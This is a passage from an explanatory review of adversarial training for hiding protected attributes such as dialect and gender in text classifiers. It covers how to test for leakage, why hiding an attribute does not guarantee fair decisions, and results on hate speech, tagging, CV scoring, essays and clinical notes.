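4. Use several kinds of attacker. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), which concerns recorded voices, nonlinear attackers consistently found leakage that linear ones missed, especially for age. Select the strongest attacker on validation data and report its accuracy on separate test data. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a permutation test, which checks whether h is more strongly related to the real group labels than to randomly shuffled ones.

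5. Keep the encoder's training texts out of the attacker's data, and put each author entirely in either the attacker's training set or its test set. Some removal methods make a linear attacker score at chance on the data used to fit them, whatever happens on new data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point this out for LEACE, a formula that removes linear traces of an attribute from finished representations.

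6. Add a second dataset from another source. Apply the existing attacker to it without retraining, as Barrett and colleagues did, and also train a new attacker on it. If only the new attacker succeeds, the second dataset leaks the attribute through different cues.

7. Balance the groups. In German customer reviews, Coavoux and colleagues' attacker predicted gender correctly 75.2% of the time, which looks like severe leakage until one learns that 75.2% of the reviews came from the same gender. An attacker could score that without reading h at all.

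8. Test within each task label as well as overall. When Parikh and colleagues aligned the overall distributions of two groups on the Adult census data, their attackers' score fell from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Among people with the same income label, it was still 0.85. He and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. After erasure, an attack on the whole dataset did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but attackers could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

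9. Run the same attackers on an encoder trained without an adversary, and train another classifier to predict the attribute directly from the text. These two results show how much there was to remove.

10. Report a confidence interval that allows for repeated authors, for example by resampling whole authors instead of individual texts. With 10,000 independent texts and two equally large groups, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so a score of 50% can't rule out leakage smaller than that. With 25 authors, it can rule out far less.

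## Does hiding the attribute make the decisions fair?

Adversarial training can change both how much the representation h reveals about the protected attribute Z and how differently the classifier treats the groups. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) found almost no relationship between the two in text classifiers, although researchers often assume that less leakage leads to fairer decisions. Hiding Z perfectly does guarantee demographic parity, but adversarial training rarely achieves this, and hiding Z partially guarantees very little.

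### What perfect hiding guarantees

In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that on balanced data, where half of each group's texts are positive, perfectly hiding the attribute guarantees equalized odds as well as demographic parity. The last step of their proof is wrong. On such data, demographic parity makes the sum of the true positive rate and the false positive rate equal for both groups, but each rate can still differ between the groups.

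Suppose an encoder detects sentiment perfectly in Standard American English (SAE) but not at all in African American English (AAE). Its output h is 1 for happy SAE tweets and 0 for sad ones, but 1 or 0 at random for AAE tweets. Half of the tweets in each dialect get a 1, so h contains no information about dialect, and even the best adversary can only guess the dialect. Yet a classifier that predicts "happy" when h = 1 finds 100% of the happy SAE tweets and only 50% of the happy AAE tweets.

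On balanced data, perfect hiding guarantees equalized odds if the classifier is also equally accurate for both groups. Accuracy within a group is (t + 1 − f)/2, where t is the true positive rate (TPR) and f is the false positive rate, so equal accuracy makes t − f the same in both groups. Perfect hiding makes t + f the same too, so t and f must each match. If accuracy differs, the TPR gap equals the difference in accuracy, which is 50 points in this example.

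Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), writing about medical images, give the condition that h must hide the attribute within each true class. This condition requires neither balanced data nor equal accuracy. The encoder in the example does not meet it. Given that a tweet is happy, an adversary could predict SAE when h = 1 and AAE when h = 0 and be right 75% of the time.

### How little partial hiding guarantees

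Edwards and Storkey's bound limits the gap in positive predictions to 2a − 1, where a is the best possible attacker's accuracy. The same reasoning limits the TPR gap if a is the best attacker's accuracy among true positives. An accuracy of 56%, the best result Elazar and Goldberg got with their default adversary, allows a gap of 12 points in positive predictions, and an accuracy of 84% allows 68. The real limit may be higher, because the best possible attacker may be more accurate than the one the researchers trained. But these limits are loose, and the actual gap can be far smaller because the task head may not use the group information.

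In their 2021 experiments on Moji, Han and colleagues measured leakage both from h and from the classifier's output scores. They used a linear attacker, for which chance was 50%:

| | Leakage from h | Leakage from output | TPR gap | True negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 points | 48.4 points |
| One adversary | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 points | 28.6 points |
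| Three diverse adversaries | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 points | 24.7 points |
| Null-space projection | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 points | 40.7 points |

A single adversary reduced leakage of the protected attribute from the classifier's output much more than leakage from its hidden representation, h. Null-space projection reduced leakage from h more than leakage from the output, and most of the gap in true positive rates between groups remained.

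This is possible because a two-class linear task head uses only one direction in h, while an attacker can use all 300 numbers. An adversary can therefore reduce the group information in that direction and leave plenty elsewhere. After null-space projection, a linear attacker could recover barely more group information from h than from the output, which suggests that the projection mostly removed information the decisions did not depend on.

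Output leakage largely restates the two gaps, so its fall is not separate evidence of fairness. If both gaps run in the direction of the training pattern, the classifier with ordinary training predicted "happy" about 40 percentage points more often for AAE tweets than for SAE tweets in this balanced test set. An attacker who guessed AAE for every "happy" prediction and SAE for every "sad" one would be right 50 + 40/2 = 70% of the time, close to the measured 70.1%.

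The frozen network beneath the trained layers may explain part of the leakage that remained in h after adversarial training. Leakage after null-space projection is low only against a linear attacker. Shen and colleagues used a nonlinear attacker on the same dataset and recovered dialect 86.7% of the time after the projection.

### Leakage and fairness across eight methods

Shen and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on Moji and on Bias in Bios. Two of the methods, FairBatch and EO_GLB, change how often the classifier trains on each group's examples or how much those examples count. Gate gives the classifier the protected attribute as an input. The two contrastive methods train the encoder to mix texts from different groups together, either overall or within each true class. The fairness score is again based on the TPR gap, and the results, in percent, are averages over five runs:

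| Method | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Biographies fairness | Biographies leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Null-space projection | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gate | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO_GLB | 90.1 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, overall | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
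| Contrastive, within class | 84.1 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

Gate reveals the attribute completely, yet its decisions are about as fair as those of the adversarially trained classifier. The overall contrastive method reveals the least about the attribute on both datasets, but on the biographies it is no fairer than ordinary training. Differences in accuracy can't explain much of this, since accuracy varied between methods by only about four points on Moji and two on the biographies.

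The within-class contrastive method is meant to hide dialect within each sentiment class, which would guarantee equalized odds, but it does not achieve this. Moji's test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of sentiment and dialect, so if h hid dialect within both classes, it would also hide it overall. An attacker can still predict dialect from h with 80.1% accuracy, so h does not hide dialect overall and therefore cannot hide it within both classes.

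Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on the biographies between hiding the attribute and fair decisions. They sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a normal distribution to each group's results, and drew 20,000 random samples from each. This sampling gives the groups equal weight but adds no evidence beyond the original 40 runs per dataset. The negative figure isn't due only to Gate, which leaks by design, because higher leakage still goes with greater fairness across the other seven averages for the biographies.

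These correlations compare different methods, each at the setting with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. They show that an engineer can't use leakage to decide which of two methods is fairer, but they don't show whether reducing leakage within one method, for example by raising the adversary weight, would narrow the gap.

Research on other kinds of model supports this. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) finds that recommender systems with the same leakage can differ on two measures of recommendation fairness. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that a language model's associations between protected attributes and loaded terms, such as slurs or prestigious job titles, can be independent of how fairly it performs.

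### Why an adversary can mistake the task for the group

Some of the leakage from the biographies is unavoidable. Few surgeons in the data are women, so an attacker who learned only a person's profession would predict gender better than chance. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) examines this problem, using "probe" for any classifier that predicts the attribute from a representation, including adversaries and attackers. If the attribute correlates with the task label, a probe can become more accurate by using task features.

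They also prove that a probe may use task features even when this brings no gain in accuracy. Suppose four texts have a group feature p and a task feature m:

| Group | p | m | Distance from the cut, using p | Distance from the cut, using p + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| B | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of p identifies every text's group, and so does the sign of p + m. Max-margin training finds the rule that keeps the nearest text as far as possible from the boundary between the groups. Here that rule is p + m, because its smallest distance is 1.41, compared with 1 for p. The probe therefore gives the task feature as much weight as the group feature, although the group feature alone would have been enough.

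This happens because m agrees with the group for the two texts nearest the cut. The proof requires this agreement only for the nearest texts. The proof assumes max-margin training, but under mild conditions a linear classifier trained long enough with cross-entropy on perfectly separable data approaches the same solution.

The classifier needs m, but an adversary that uses m penalises the encoder for keeping it. An attacker that uses m can also indicate leakage when h contains no group features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma demonstrated this by probing a classifier that did not use the attribute. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the attribute and the task label were unrelated, and it rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation between the two in the probe's data.

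### A representation that defeats the adversary but keeps the group

Their theorem on adversarial removal shows that an adversary's accuracy can't always distinguish a clean encoder from one that still uses the group. A small example illustrates the problem. Let m and p each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let h = m + 0.5p:

| m | p | h | Sign of h | Is h above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
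| +1 | +1 | 1.5 | + | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | + | No |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | − | No |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | − | No |

A cut at 0 predicts m perfectly and p only half the time, as it would if h were m alone. But h also depends on p. An attacker who moves the cut to 1 and guesses p = +1 above it and p = −1 below it is right for three of the four combinations of m and p, or 75%. An attacker with a hidden layer could recover p every time, because each combination gives a different value of h.

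The decisions are fair at a cut of 0, but a higher cut or noisier texts would make them unfair. If an engineer raised the cut to 1 to accept only the most confident cases, the classifier would find every positive text with p = +1 and none with p = −1. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 were added to h, the true positive rate at the original cut would be 93% for p = +1 and 69% for p = −1. If h were m alone, the same noise would give a rate of 84% for both groups.

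The theorem says when training might prefer an encoder like this. A trainable linear layer combines task features and group features into h, and a linear task head and a linear adversary both use h. The proof has two parts:

1. **Accuracy can't tell the encoders apart.** Some encoder that uses the group features gives the task head a larger margin than the clean encoder does. Both encoders classify every training text correctly, so h has the same sign for every text in both cases. The adversary only multiplies h by a number and checks the sign, so its accuracy is also the same.
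2. **Training can favour the encoder that uses the group.** Under further conditions, this encoder also does better on the combined objective, the task loss minus the adversary's loss. Training would then move away from the clean encoder even if it started there.

Both parts assume that the underlying features are frozen and keep task and group information separate. They also assume that each set of features predicts its own label perfectly, and that the group features predict the task label for the texts nearest the task head's decision boundary. The second part uses max-margin losses with equal weight (λ = 1). It also requires that the task and group labels agree for those texts, and that the group features help the task head more on them than they help the adversary on its own hardest texts.

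The first part is less damaging than it sounds, because the encoder trains against the adversary's loss, not its accuracy. In the small example, the best adversary with a cut at 0 is right only half the time, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.587, below the 0.693 of random guessing. Gradient reversal would therefore still push p out of h. Training the task head would not counteract this, since using p brings half of the texts closer to its cut. The second part is the stronger argument against adversarial training, but it needs the most assumptions.

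### The spuriousness score

Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose measuring a classifier's reliance on the attribute from its errors instead of from leakage. They take the texts that go against the correlation in the data, such as happy SAE tweets and sad AAE tweets in Moji, and calculate

spuriousness = |1 − (the classifier's accuracy on these texts) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on these texts)|

The clean classifier trains on texts from only one group, so it can't learn to base its predictions on group membership. If a clean classifier reached 70% accuracy on such tweets, Han and colleagues' classifier without an adversary, which was 51.5% accurate, would score about 0.26, and their classifier with one, which was 63.9% accurate, would score about 0.09.

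On artificial sentences, the researchers could change the attribute and observe how much the predicted probability changed. The spuriousness score's correlation with this more direct measure was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were flipped at random and 0.95 when 30% were.

The clean classifier is the score's main weakness when the attribute is dialect. For the race experiments, it was trained only on tweets labelled as written by white authors, but half or more of the texts that go against the pattern may be in African American English (AAE). If it handles AAE poorly, its accuracy will be low and the classifier under test will look less dependent on dialect than it is. The score also combines both groups' errors, so it can't replace separate true positive rates for each group.

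### Results on real text

Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained the language model RoBERTa together with a linear task head and a linear adversary. On the MultiNLI dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". The other two datasets came from Elazar and Goldberg's work. The task was to predict mentions while hiding gender in PAN16, and to predict sentiment while hiding race in Blodgett and colleagues' tweets. Each had 8,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The researchers varied the correlation between the task and the attribute, and tried adversary weights from 0.00001 to 2.

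On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. None of the weights tested brought the score to zero.

They also tested whether adversarial training could damage a clean classifier. They first trained one on MultiNLI data in which negation and contradiction were unrelated, and its spuriousness score was low. The score rose when they continued with adversarial training on data in which the two were correlated. The new data could have caused this rise without the adversary, because it contained a shortcut that the old data did not. To test this, they needed to compare against ordinary training continued on the same correlated data, but they do not report that comparison.

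The artificial sentences provide better evidence. The task was to detect number words, and the researchers made sentences with number words longer so that classifiers could use length as a shortcut. Classifiers trained normally did not use length at any level of label noise. Those trained with an adversary did not use it when the labels were perfect, but did when 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong. More dropout reduced this dependence on length, which the adversary had introduced.

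Null-space projection did worse. When Kumar, Tan and Sharma applied it repeatedly to clean classifiers, accuracy fell to chance on every correlated version of MultiNLI and below 60% on the correlated Twitter data. Stopping early did not reliably help, because the first projections could mix group features into the task features.

### Why gaps can fall anyway

These results show that adversarial training can fail, but not that it usually does. The theorem covers frozen features and linear networks, while many adversaries have hidden layers and many encoders continue to be trained. Kumar, Tan and Sharma acknowledge that freezing the features is a limitation, and they trained the whole encoder in their experiments on real text, but their adversary was still linear. It also did not receive the task label, which puts it at a disadvantage on correlated data.

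Han and colleagues measured large improvements on similar tweets, as did Shen and colleagues. Both groups used an encoder pretrained on more than a billion tweets and trained their classifiers on 100,000 examples, so their results may differ from Kumar, Tan and Sharma's because of the data, the encoder or the adversary.

The gaps can fall even when the attribute remains in the representation, perhaps because the adversary acts partly as regularisation and discourages the classifier from relying on the skew in its training set. Shen and colleagues suggest that this also explains the rise in accuracy on Moji's balanced test set. On the biographies, whose training and test sets were not deliberately made to differ, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.9%. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect less benefit when training and test data have the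 same distribution. In that case, hiding information that ordinary training would reveal may unavoidably do harm. The primer uses this to explain why several benchmark studies found no consistent improvement from fair representations.

### What to measure

The right measurement depends on what the engineer wants the adversary to achieve:

| Aim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | True and false positive rates for each group |
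| Equal rates of positive decisions | Share of positive predictions in each group |
| No reliance on a skew in the training data | Accuracy on texts that go against the skew, compared with a clean classifier |
| Privacy, or safe reuse of h for other tasks | Fresh attackers' accuracy on h, overall and within each true class |

For a classifier with one fixed use, the decisions matter most, and the engineer should measure them directly even if leakage is low. The measurements should use the deployed system's threshold and be repeated if it changes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also recommend checking that a removal method does not cause a classifier that ignored the attribute to start using it. That check should include, for comparison, a second copy of the classifier that continues ordinary training on the same data.

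The test texts should come from the population the classifier will serve, because of the limits Lechner and colleagues proved for new populations. Checking demographic parity requires only texts and group labels, but checking equalized odds also requires the correct task labels.

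## What has the method achieved on real language tasks?

Adversarial training has narrowed gaps between groups in part-of-speech tagging and CV scoring and reduced false alarms in one hate speech experiment, usually with little loss of accuracy. On another hate speech dataset, false alarms became slightly more common. All of these results come from research datasets, not from systems in use.

### False alarms on African American English

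Hate speech detectors flag tweets in African American English (AAE) unusually often. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with either Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset, the largest of the five, labeled 17.8% of the first group's tweets abusive and 8.0% of the second's. Comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword usually shrank the differences but did not eliminate them.

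The problem comes partly from the training labels. Xia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators were more likely to call a comment abusive if it was in African American English (AAE), unless they had information about dialect and race. The same study found false positive rates of up to 46% for AAE.

Xia and colleagues tested whether an adversary could reduce these false alarms. They knew of no dataset with labels for both toxicity and dialect, so they took two toxicity datasets and inferred each tweet's dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' language model. The Founta dataset has about 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The 2017 Davidson dataset has about 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither. They classed a tweet as AAE if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it was AAE, and as non-AAE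 otherwise.

The encoder was an LSTM that read each tweet in both directions. After ordinary training, Xia and colleagues ran ten rounds of the alternating procedure described earlier, with a 50% target and a weight of α = 0.05 on the task loss. Each round trained the adversary for two epochs and the encoder and task head for two. They kept the version with the lowest false positive rate on validation data, and chose the ordinary classifier the same way.

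They also tested both classifiers on 20,000 AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. They assumed all of these tweets were harmless and, as a rough check, searched them for 20 hate speech terms. About 2% of the tweets contained one, compared with about 20% in the toxicity datasets.

The table gives false positive rates on AAE tweets, before and after adversarial training:

| Training data | Test data | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called hateful |
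|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | 20.9% → 17.7% | 3.2% → 2.6% |
| Founta | Blodgett | 16.4% → 14.3% | 5.0% → 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson | 38.3% → 42.6% | 0.7% → 2.1% |
| Davidson | Blodgett | 23.7% → 24.3% | 0.3% → 0.8% |

Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3% on the Founta data and from 91.9% to 90.7% on the Davidson data, while macro-F1 rose by less than a point on both.

The Founta result is encouraging but incomplete, because Xia and colleagues give false positive rates only for AAE. A classifier that flagged fewer tweets in every dialect would also improve on this measure, so the gap between dialects may not have narrowed. The encoder also kept much of the dialect information. The adversary's accuracy fell by only about 2 to 10 points, and training for longer caused a sharp drop in hate speech accuracy. Using several adversaries usually hid the dialect better but did not reliably reduce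 false positives.

### What went wrong with the Davidson data

Xia and colleagues blame the makeup of the Davidson test set. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, so the classifier could improve on only the 49 labelled non-toxic. In the Founta test set, 71% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic.

With 49 tweets, the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two more errors, and each rate has a standard error of about seven points. But a small test set can't explain the results on the Blodgett tweets, where the share wrongly called hateful rose from 0.28% to 0.83%, or about 110 more tweets out of 20,000.

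A better explanation is the mix of tweets in the training data. If it matched the mix in the test set, the classifier was trained on about 32 toxic AAE tweets for every harmless one. It then had few examples of harmless AAE to learn from, and treating the dialect as a sign of toxicity lowered its task loss.

The way tweets were collected probably contributed to the 97% figure, in addition to biased annotation. The Davidson dataset consists of tweets that contained terms from a hate speech lexicon, whereas the Founta dataset began with a random sample and added lexicon matches later. Some of the lexicon's terms are common in casual AAE, so the search would have selected AAE tweets that annotators were likely to call offensive. The figure doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

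Biased labels also distort the evaluation. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmless AAE tweets, 40 of which annotators wrongly labelled toxic. A classifier flags 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. Its measured false positive rate is 12/60, or 20%, but it has flagged 42% of the harmless tweets. This is why Xia and colleagues regard their measured rates as lower bounds. If an adversary then stops the classifier from flagging 10 of the 30 mislabelled tweets it had flagged, its measured false positive rate stays at 20%, but its measured accuracy falls because each correction counts as a missed toxic tweet. So some of the accuracy that Xia and colleagues' classifiers lost may have been agreement with biased annotators.

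### Hate speech detection with RoBERTa

Iftimie and Zinn repeated the experiment with a transformer in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (written in 2020, posted in 2025). They compared Xia and colleagues' procedure with Beutel and colleagues' gradient reversal on the Founta data, training on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets.

In the first training set, as in the original data, a larger share of AAE tweets than of other tweets was labeled abusive. Neither method much changed the difference in false positives. The adversary's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but this isn't evidence that the encoder had hidden the dialect. An adversary can score that low by being consistently wrong, or by classifying nearly every tweet as AAE when most of the test tweets are not.

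In the second training set, both dialects had the same mix of labels, so dialect no longer helped to predict toxicity. The results improved, but only on some measures:

| | No adversary | Xia and colleagues' procedure | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 77.0% | 74.9% |
| AAE tweets wrongly called abusive | 10.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| White-aligned tweets wrongly called abusive | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
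| AAE tweets wrongly called hateful | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| White-aligned tweets wrongly called hateful | 2.3% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

The gap in false "abusive" labels narrowed from 5.8 points to 3.9 with one method and 2.7 with the other. But both methods wrongly classified more tweets in African American English as hateful, which is a more serious label.

Talukdar and colleagues combined their adversary with training on the words that annotators had marked as evidence, and the combined system was 76.3% accurate. They report ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy as 69.2% in one comparison and 74.8% in another, so the improvement could be 7.1 points or 1.5. The adversary alone cut the gap in explanation quality from 0.058 to 0.036, while training on the marked words alone cut it only to 0.052. They did not report false positive rates for each group.

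### Part-of-speech tagging and review ratings

Li and colleagues found larger benefits on unfamiliar text. For their first task, part-of-speech tagging, they pretrained a tagger on general web text, then used 600 hand-tagged sentences from Trustpilot, a review website where users state their age and gender. Two adversaries, each with a weight of 0.001, were trained to predict these attributes.

Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.3% for reviewers over 45 and from 89.9% to 92.0% for those under 35, which narrowed the age gap from 1.5 points to 0.3. The gender gap was only 0.2 points to begin with and fell to 0.1. Li and colleagues then tested the tagger on three kinds of African American text that it had not seen in training:

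| Text | No adversary | With adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | 73.7% | 80.5% |
| Subtitles | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Tweets | 59.9% | 65.4% |

These are some of the largest accuracy gains in this literature, but neither adversary predicted dialect or race, so removing dialect information can't have been the training goal. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training improved accuracy on the reviews by acting as regularisation, and the same may be true here. However, such a large effect from a weight of 0.001 is surprising, and they did not test whether another form of regularisation would have worked as well.

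Their second task was to predict a review's rating, from one to five stars, while hiding the author's age, gender and country. The F1 score was 40.1 without adversaries and 40.2 with all three. The adversaries' accuracy fell considerably:

| Attribute | Guessing the largest group | No adversarial training | Hiding this attribute only | Hiding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 57.8% | 65.3% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
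| Gender | 62.3% | 66.9% | 62.9% | 62.5% |
| Country | 20.0% | 53.4% | 22.1% | 28.1% |

Li and colleagues used these figures to measure privacy, with the adversaries from training as the attackers. That is a weak test, since newly trained attackers in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments did 5 to 9 points better than the adversaries. Coavoux and colleagues, who also used Trustpilot reviews, trained a separate attacker after freezing the encoder.

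Their results suggest that there was little gender information to hide. Without a defence, their attacker predicted gender at most 1.2 points more accurately than always guessing the larger group would. For age, the advantage ranged from 0.2 points on American reviews to 10.5 on French ones. They trained a separate model for each country, so they could not check Li and colleagues' strongest privacy result, the fall in country prediction from 53.4% to 22.1%. The improvement in tagging accuracy does not depend on how well the adversaries measured privacy.

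### CV scoring

Two recent studies of recruitment used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV combines a short biography from Bias in Bios with seven measures of competence, such as education and experience. The dataset's builders calculated a fair score for each candidate, then made a second set of scores biased against women. Researchers can train a model on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and check its shortlist against the fair scores.

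Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, trained a small network on top of a frozen BERT encoder. They compared adversarial training with masking. For masking, they identified influential gendered words, replaced them and the candidates' names with a blank token, and retrained the network. Recall here is the share of the 500 candidates with the highest fair scores whom the model also ranked in its top 500.

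| Training | Women in the top 500 | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, masking | 49.2% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversary | 45.8% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

Masking brought the shortlist closer to equal numbers of men and women, but adversarial training put more of the best candidates on it. Adversarial training even outperformed training on fair scores, which suggests that some of its advantage came from regularisation or from variation between training runs. Results with RoBERTa were similar. Some gender information remained after adversarial training, since a plot of the representations still showed men and women in separate clusters within each type of job.

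Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested gradient reversal with nine pretrained text encoders. They used both the original biographies and a scrubbed version without names, pronouns or titles. Scrubbing reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 97% or more to between 75% and 80%. Averaging their results over the nine encoders gives:

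| Biographies | Adversary | Ratio of women to men in the top 100* | Recall | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.28 | 67% | 54 points |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 76% | 31 points |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.75 | 74% | 16 points |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 0.76 | 78% | 19 points |

*Or of men to women, whichever is smaller.

The adversary helped greatly on the original biographies, but scrubbing alone produced a more balanced shortlist, even though the selection rule allowed a larger loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness on the original text. On the scrubbed biographies, adding an adversary raised recall by about five points but did not consistently improve fairness. The difference between gaps of 16 and 19 points is small, because each qualified candidate changes recall for their gender by about two points.

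Both studies test the adversary under favourable conditions. The bias in FairCVdb was added deliberately, and gender has no connection with the fair scores, so a model can ignore gender without losing useful information. Real hiring records may contain genuine differences in experience between groups, as well as unmeasured biases. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys say the method needs validation on real recruitment data before operational use.

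### Essays and clinical notes

In essay scoring, the adversary reduced unfairness but lowered accuracy. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, combined two collections with about 30,800 essays. Among essays that humans scored above 0.8 out of 1, the model underrated writers with English as a second language compared with native speakers. An adversary with λ = 0.1 reduced this gap from 0.103 to 0.071, but agreement with human scores, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.728 to 0.701.

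Fan and Yun used the adversary as a baseline for their own method, and they report only one weight for the adversary. About two-thirds of the second-language essays came from a collection with no native speakers, so the adversary could partly predict a writer's background by recognising the collection. The encoder would then learn to hide differences between the collections that are unrelated to language background.

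Results on clinical notes were weaker. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, trained BERT on hospital notes with an adversary that predicted the patient's gender. They then froze the encoder and used it for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or identifying a disease. The number of tasks with a statistically significant gender gap fell from 13 to 9 for recall, but stayed at 25 for the rate of positive predictions and at 20 for specificity (the share of negatives classified correctly).

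Some of the fall from 13 to 9 may be due to chance, since 57 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms even if no gaps existed. A new classifier could still recover gender from the representation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say the improvement is not enough for deployment in a high-stakes medical setting. They suggest their adversary was too weak for an encoder as large as BERT. They also question the goal of demographic parity, since some diseases are more common in one gender.

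Engineers can also adapt the method to search. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (2021) describes a BERT search ranker that learns from pairs of relevant and irrelevant documents, while a gradient-reversal adversary predicts each document's protected label.

None of these studies followed a classifier after an organisation started using it, and no published study seems to have done so. Such a study could compare, for example, how often moderators overturn automatic removals on appeal for each dialect, before and after adding the adversary.

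### Whom the labels describe

One objection to this work, as with Moji, is that dialect is not race. Researchers also use different rules to label dialect. If Blodgett and colleagues' model gives a tweet a 60% probability of AAE and 30% of white-aligned English, Xia and colleagues would count it as non-AAE, while Iftimie and Zinn would count it as AAE, although both studies used the Founta data. The same model labels the training and test tweets, so an improvement may not extend to forms of AAE that the model fails to recognise.

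Hiding dialect from a moderation classifier does not justify a claim of racial fairness. If the classifier penalises a dialect, dialect is arguably the right thing to hide, whoever the author is, because its only input is the text. But Davidson and colleagues describe earlier work in which a classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". A Black author who mentions being Black in Standard American English could face the same kind of error, and hiding dialect would not prevent it.

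Binary labels also leave people out. Xia and colleagues' experiment put tweets in language associated with Hispanic Americans in the same non-AAE group as white-aligned tweets, so the results would not show errors specific to the Hispanic-aligned tweets. Gender labels may also be wrong. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, point out that hospital records of transgender and nonbinary patients often show the sex assigned at birth. An adversary trained on that field would learn from incorrect labels for some of these patients and have no category for others.

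Peña and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they depend on existing data, but they expect their research to extend to other definitions of gender. Adversarial training can handle more than two groups, as Li and colleagues showed with five countries, but finding enough examples is harder. Xue and colleagues searched 331,794 clinical notes for terms such as "nonbinary", read the matches, and found 366 notes about gender-expansive patients. This count leaves out patients whose notes don't mention their identity. Xue and colleagues used the labels to set a separate decision threshold for each group, not to train an adversary.

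### When dialect carries meaning

The hardest objection to answer is that dialect can help a classifier understand a text. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi note in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) that some slurs against African Americans are not considered offensive when members of the community use them. Davidson and colleagues likewise expected one such word to be more negative in white-aligned tweets.

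Suppose a word appears in 100 AAE tweets, 5 of them hateful, and in 100 white-aligned tweets, 60 of them hateful. If nothing else in the tweets helps identify the hateful ones, a classifier that can't detect dialect must either flag all 200, including 95 harmless AAE tweets, or flag none and miss all 65 hateful ones. A classifier that can detect dialect could flag only the white-aligned tweets, catching 60 hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 40. Information about dialect also seems to have helped Sap and colleagues' annotators, since it made them less likely to call AAE abusive.

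Essay scoring has a similar problem. Grammatical errors may indicate that English is the writer's second language, but they can also justify a lower score. Fan and Yun found that their model did not distinguish such errors from long, complex sentences, which deserve no penalty. An adversary that predicts only the writer's background cannot determine which of these cues the encoder should keep.

The adversary removes only part of the dialect information, and other words in a tweet often make its meaning clear. Xia and colleagues' classifier lost only about one point of accuracy, so it probably kept most of the information it needed. However, that accuracy was measured against labels from annotators who may have misread the dialect, so the small loss is less reassuring.

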